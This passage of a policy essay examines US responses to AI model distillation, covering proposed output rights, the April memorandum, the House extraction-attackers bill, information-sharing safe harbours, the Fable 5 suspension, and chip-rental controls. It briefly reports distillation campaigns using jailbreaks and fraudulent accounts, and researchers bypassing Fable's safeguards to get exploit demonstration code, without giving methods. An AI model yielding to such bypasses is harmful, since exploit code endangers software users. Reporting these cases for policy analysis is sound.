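The right need not last long. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from taking a rival's fresh stories and selling them as its own, although nobody owns the facts in the news. The protection lasted only while the news had commercial value. Later courts have severely narrowed the doctrine, partly because of preemption, but Congress could create something similar for AI. Six months of protection would cover most of the lead providers now have over open-weight models.

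Model outputs are now all over the web, so developers can collect them by accident, as DeepSeek says it did. A university team that trains an open model on web pages can't tell which of them came from a protected model. The team could face a claim over text it collected unknowingly, and current tests are not good enough to clear it quickly. Large companies could pay for lawyers or license one another's outputs, but a small developer of open-weight models might have to stop.

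Customers would also lose some control over a large share of their writing if Anthropic kept a right to forbid others from training on it. A business that pays Claude to draft its manuals currently owns the drafts and can let anyone train on them. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from the learning that builds up through training and feedback. A right designed to protect that learning would have to apply to each text no matter who held it.

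The existing bans already affect researchers. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened people who published unwelcome results, claiming that their work amounted to distillation. A property right would make such threats more serious unless it included a clear exception for research. Sokhansanj worries about power concentrating in a few companies, and a property right would add to that concentration.

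Some evidence also suggests that rights of this kind don't achieve their purpose. The EU created its database right in 1996 to encourage investment in databases, but a 2005 European Commission review found no proof that the right had increased database production. AI companies currently have ample investment, so a similar right for model outputs might add little to what the leading companies spend while placing a considerable burden on smaller developers.

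A new right would also be hard to reconcile with the providers' own fair use defence. In 2025 Judge Alsup, who also decided the X case, ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use. Anthropic still paid $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded others from pirate libraries, according to Lichtenberg. If Anthropic can fairly train on a novel without the author's permission, it is hard to see why a competitor's training on Claude's answers should count as theft.

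The providers' best answer is that distillers use the outputs to compete with the company that produced them. A federal judge in Delaware made a similar distinction in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025). Ross had trained a legal search tool on material from Thomson Reuters, which sells a rival tool, and the judge rejected its fair use defence. But authors and newspapers make the same complaint about AI companies, whose models write stories and summarise the news. A provider that relied on this argument against a distiller could expect authors and newspapers to use it against the provider.

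## What can governments add to a company's own protections?

A company can close a suspected copier's account, but only a government can make a bank reveal who paid for it or stop a foreign rival from buying chips. Government investigators can use computer-misuse law to get records from resellers and cloud companies. Intelligence agencies may see the copier's side of a campaign, whereas the company sees only the requests that reach its own computers. A government can also freeze assets, restrict exports and let competitors cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid.

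By early December 2026, the US had used few of these powers against distillation. It had issued a White House memorandum and the three-agency advisory, and Congress was considering several bills. Its two strongest measures that year were an order against Anthropic's newest models and a rule on rented computing power, but both mainly served other purposes.

### The April memorandum

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent the memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it accuses foreign entities, mostly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models.

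Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the administration's promises to tell American AI companies who is attempting large-scale distillation and how, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these promises imposes a penalty. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank's policy memo, asks the White House to go further by specifying how it would hold copiers accountable and by addressing the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

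Sokhansanj quotes Kratsios calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models and keeping AI competitive. But Kratsios objects to covert campaigns that undermine American research, which the memorandum calls "unacceptable", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. That leaves open who decides whether a particular use is legitimate.

The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June, a presidential memorandum on military AI directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to help "willing private-sector companies" protect their models from theft and copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

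### Whom the House bill would list

The most developed bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. It would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and let the president freeze the assets of companies responsible for the attacks.

As introduced, the bill defines an attack as extracting, without authorisation, a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve bypassing an access control, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid training on the outputs. A foreign start-up that openly trained a model on answers from an account in its own name could therefore count as an attacker just for breaking such terms.

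So under the bill, whether distillation is legitimate depends on each provider's contract. Critics think a private contract is a poor basis for federal sanctions, because terms differ between companies and can change often. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says they would limit sanctions to systematic extraction that also involves deliberate account fraud. That would cover the campaigns Anthropic described but not the honest start-up.

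Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and timing, a focus on particular skills, or the use of coordinated accounts. Providers' monitoring relies on much the same signs, which honest customers sometimes show too. A wrong inference by officials would do more harm than one by a provider, because a company that loses an account can complain to the provider, while a listed company would be on a State Department website for up to five years.

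The bill would also cover foreign "fraudulent account network providers", which knowingly sell or arrange accounts that get round an AI provider's location limits. Many proxy resellers fit this description. The definition would exclude services that only hide people's location so they can use the internet freely.

| Deadline after the bill becomes law | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 180 days | The Secretary of State finishes assessing who has carried out attacks and who has supplied the accounts |
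| 210 days | The Commerce Department reports to Congress and publishes advice on detecting attacks |
| 210 days | A committee of agencies votes on adding companies to the Entity List, whose members need a US licence to receive American goods and technology |
| No deadline | The State Department publishes the list of attackers, and the president may freeze assets |

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessment would be due on 30 June, about six months later. A three-month lead over the best open-weight model would last only half that time.

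Read literally, the bill as introduced limits the Entity List vote to attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete. If the State Department used its full 180 days, the committee would vote on only 30 days of conduct, and the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not count. The power to freeze assets, however, does extend to earlier attacks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker. The full House had not yet voted on it. Associated Press (2026) quoted an analyst, Chan, who thought President Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before visiting Beijing in May. Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill in mid-November, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would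 give American developers more time to make their models safe.

Both parties support the general idea. In the Senate, Republican Bill Hagerty and Democrat Andy Kim have their own proposal. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October on another bipartisan bill, which would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on defending against distillation. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

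The House bill may have a better chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Just Security raised that possibility in the spring. By 15 October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but the two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

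### Letting rivals compare notes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that the companies shared little about distillation because they weren't sure what competition law allowed. The Just Security article argues that courts would probably accept narrow sharing of security information, since they weigh a practice's benefits against its harm to competition. But a company's lawyers would have to consider each case, and a list of accounts is of little use if their review delays it by a month.

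A safe harbour would remove that doubt by stating in advance what companies may share. Just Security proposes doing this in two steps, as the US did for cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that competition law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. In 2015 Congress included an exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The writer's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the two agencies for similar guidance on distillation.

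The 2015 act is an imperfect fit. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so the exemption would more easily cover a campaign that used stolen payment cards than one that used honestly opened accounts. The act also doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, and a list of suspected distillers' accounts is a kind of customer list.

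Congress extended the act only to 30 September 2026 while it considered a longer renewal, and it is unclear whether the exemption has continued since. If it has lapsed, companies have lost even this partial protection and have to rely on the general rule that reasonable cooperation is lawful.

A new safe harbour could cover payment details, network addresses and methods of attack, and let each provider decide for itself whom to refuse. Sokhansanj supports a targeted version. It would cost the public little and wouldn't depend on anyone in China changing their behaviour.

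### When Washington cut off Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a company from selling a model's behaviour. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

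Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the order only to "the US government" and says the letter cited national security but gave no details. The Commerce Department administers these controls, and its head, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter that later withdrew them.

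The order was a response to a bypass of Fable's safeguards, not to distillation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that older and weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

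On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In a letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick said the company had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity.

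An order like this would protect the model from copying while it lasted, but only by denying it to honest customers too. A narrower order that admitted Americans would require every user to prove their nationality, and resellers already buy other people's identities. It would also give officials much influence over a company's business. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

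*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 22 July a senior official's claim that Moonshot had covertly distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. By then, Fable had been on general sale for only about 24 days, three before the suspension and the rest after it. Moonshot could have collected many answers in that time, but it would have had to train on them very quickly. This supports Lambert's doubt that Fable had any effect on K3.

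### Chips rented abroad

The November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricts computing power. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips could still rent them in other countries, and the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop them from getting round the chip controls this way.

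Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing such power have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

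The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Centres that work together as a single system count as one, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work across several buildings.

A distiller could do a lot of copying below that threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They could train a 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens in 45 minutes, but would need about five months to train DeepSeek-R1 from scratch. The rule therefore hinders copying much less than it hinders building a large model, though it may lengthen Z.AI's delay.

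The same rule deleted the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Any future limit on exporting a model will probably need an individual order, as Fable's did, or a new regulation.

### Would sanctions stop the copying?

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, says the bill would close a loophole through which China gets round chip controls. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions would be better at punishing distillation than at stopping it. The case of Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, already provides some evidence on this. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company had helped modernise China's military. Anthropic's September report nevertheless describes a distillation campaign by Zhipu in summer 2026.

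Putting a company on the Entity List limits what American suppliers may send to it under its own name. A distiller that buys Claude through a reseller in Singapore is already hiding its name, so being listed changes little for it. Zhipu's case shows that a listed company can carry on distilling. It doesn't show that every sanction would fail, since the US hadn't listed Zhipu for copying or offered to take it off the list if it stopped.

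Freezing a laboratory's assets would be harsher, because it would cut the laboratory off from American payments, hosting and customers, and make any foreign bank that relied on dollars wary of dealing with it. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it sells cloud services abroad, so it has far more to lose than a laboratory that earns most of its money in China.

Just Security argues that threatening a penalty is more useful than imposing it. Under the House bill, the president "may" freeze assets, so he could hold back if a laboratory gave up its fraudulent accounts and let others verify that it had. Once the US has imposed the full penalty, a laboratory has no further reason to stop copying unless it believes that stopping would get the penalty lifted. The threat also works only if the US can tell whether copying has stopped, which is hard when a laboratory can buy transcripts instead of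 using fraudulent accounts.

Sanctions on named companies also miss laboratories that copy indirectly. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues, in research cited by Just Security, that abilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through published methods and open weights. Those other laboratories never need to contact an American provider.

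Beijing could also carry out the countermeasures that Martindale reported it was threatening. It has strong ones available. During a tariff dispute in 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A president who values a trade agreement may decide that punishing a few laboratories isn't worth that risk, and the laboratories know this.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, seems to have become more cautious and has reportedly banned the distillation of rivals' models. It was not among the accused companies, and it may lose little from the ban because its popular apps give it plenty of data. Its large business abroad also gives it more reason than most to avoid sanctions. Outsiders can't check whether its engineers obey the ban, but ByteDance's decision suggests that pressure may work best on companies that need distillation least.

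Criminal investigations and shared intelligence seem more likely than sanctions to reduce copying, because they can expose the accounts and payments that copying depends on. They work best outside China, because resellers run many of their servers in other countries, where friendly police forces can seize records. New resellers would still replace the old ones, so governments would have to continue these efforts.

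### What it would cost everyone else

As introduced, the House bill defines an "entity of concern" to include any foreign person or company, Chinese or not, that carries out an extraction attack on an American model. A French start-up that broke Anthropic's terms could therefore appear on the same public list as DeepSeek. Because the definition covers only foreigners, the bill would do nothing about xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models.

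This would make it harder to win the allied help that the bill calls for. 何 reports proposals that the US agree common rules with countries such as Britain, Japan, Canada and France, and publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists. As introduced, the bill bars the State Department from publishing a provider's confidential information on the list without permission, so a listed company might never see the account records behind the accusation.

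The computing rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. A Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers may therefore have to wait for a licence while a nearby American-owned competitor does not.

In the US, cloud companies and resellers of model access would have to check whether their customers belong to a listed laboratory. Businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models could face a harder problem if the US froze the developer's assets. Just Security recommends general licences and time to adjust. It is also unclear how far such sanctions could apply to weights that anyone can download for free. The sanctions law the bill relies on exempts "informational materials", and judges used that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok.

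Developers of open-weight models also worry that the House bill could discourage legitimate research. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that wants Congress to act against model theft, says the bill needs changes to prevent this. The critics 何 cites want the bill to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research.

A proposed clause in the defence bill raises a similar difficulty by extending restrictions on certain AI models to models "derived" from them. The word is fairly clear when a developer has taken a restricted model's weights and trained them further. An expert with access to both sets of weights can often find the relationship by comparing them. But a developer can also train a model on a restricted model's outputs, and then there may be no common weights to compare.

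The Shanghai researchers' version of Qwen2.5-72B derives from Alibaba's model through its weights and from OpenAI's o1 through its training data. If "derived" includes training data, a model built in Ohio on web pages that quote Qwen might also count as derived from Qwen, and its developer would probably have no way of knowing. Current watermark tests aren't sensitive enough to establish whether a model was trained on such pages.

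A definition limited to weights would be much easier to enforce, but a developer could avoid it by training a new model on the restricted model's answers. Including outputs would cover that case, but it would impose a burden of proof that small developers and university teams can't meet.
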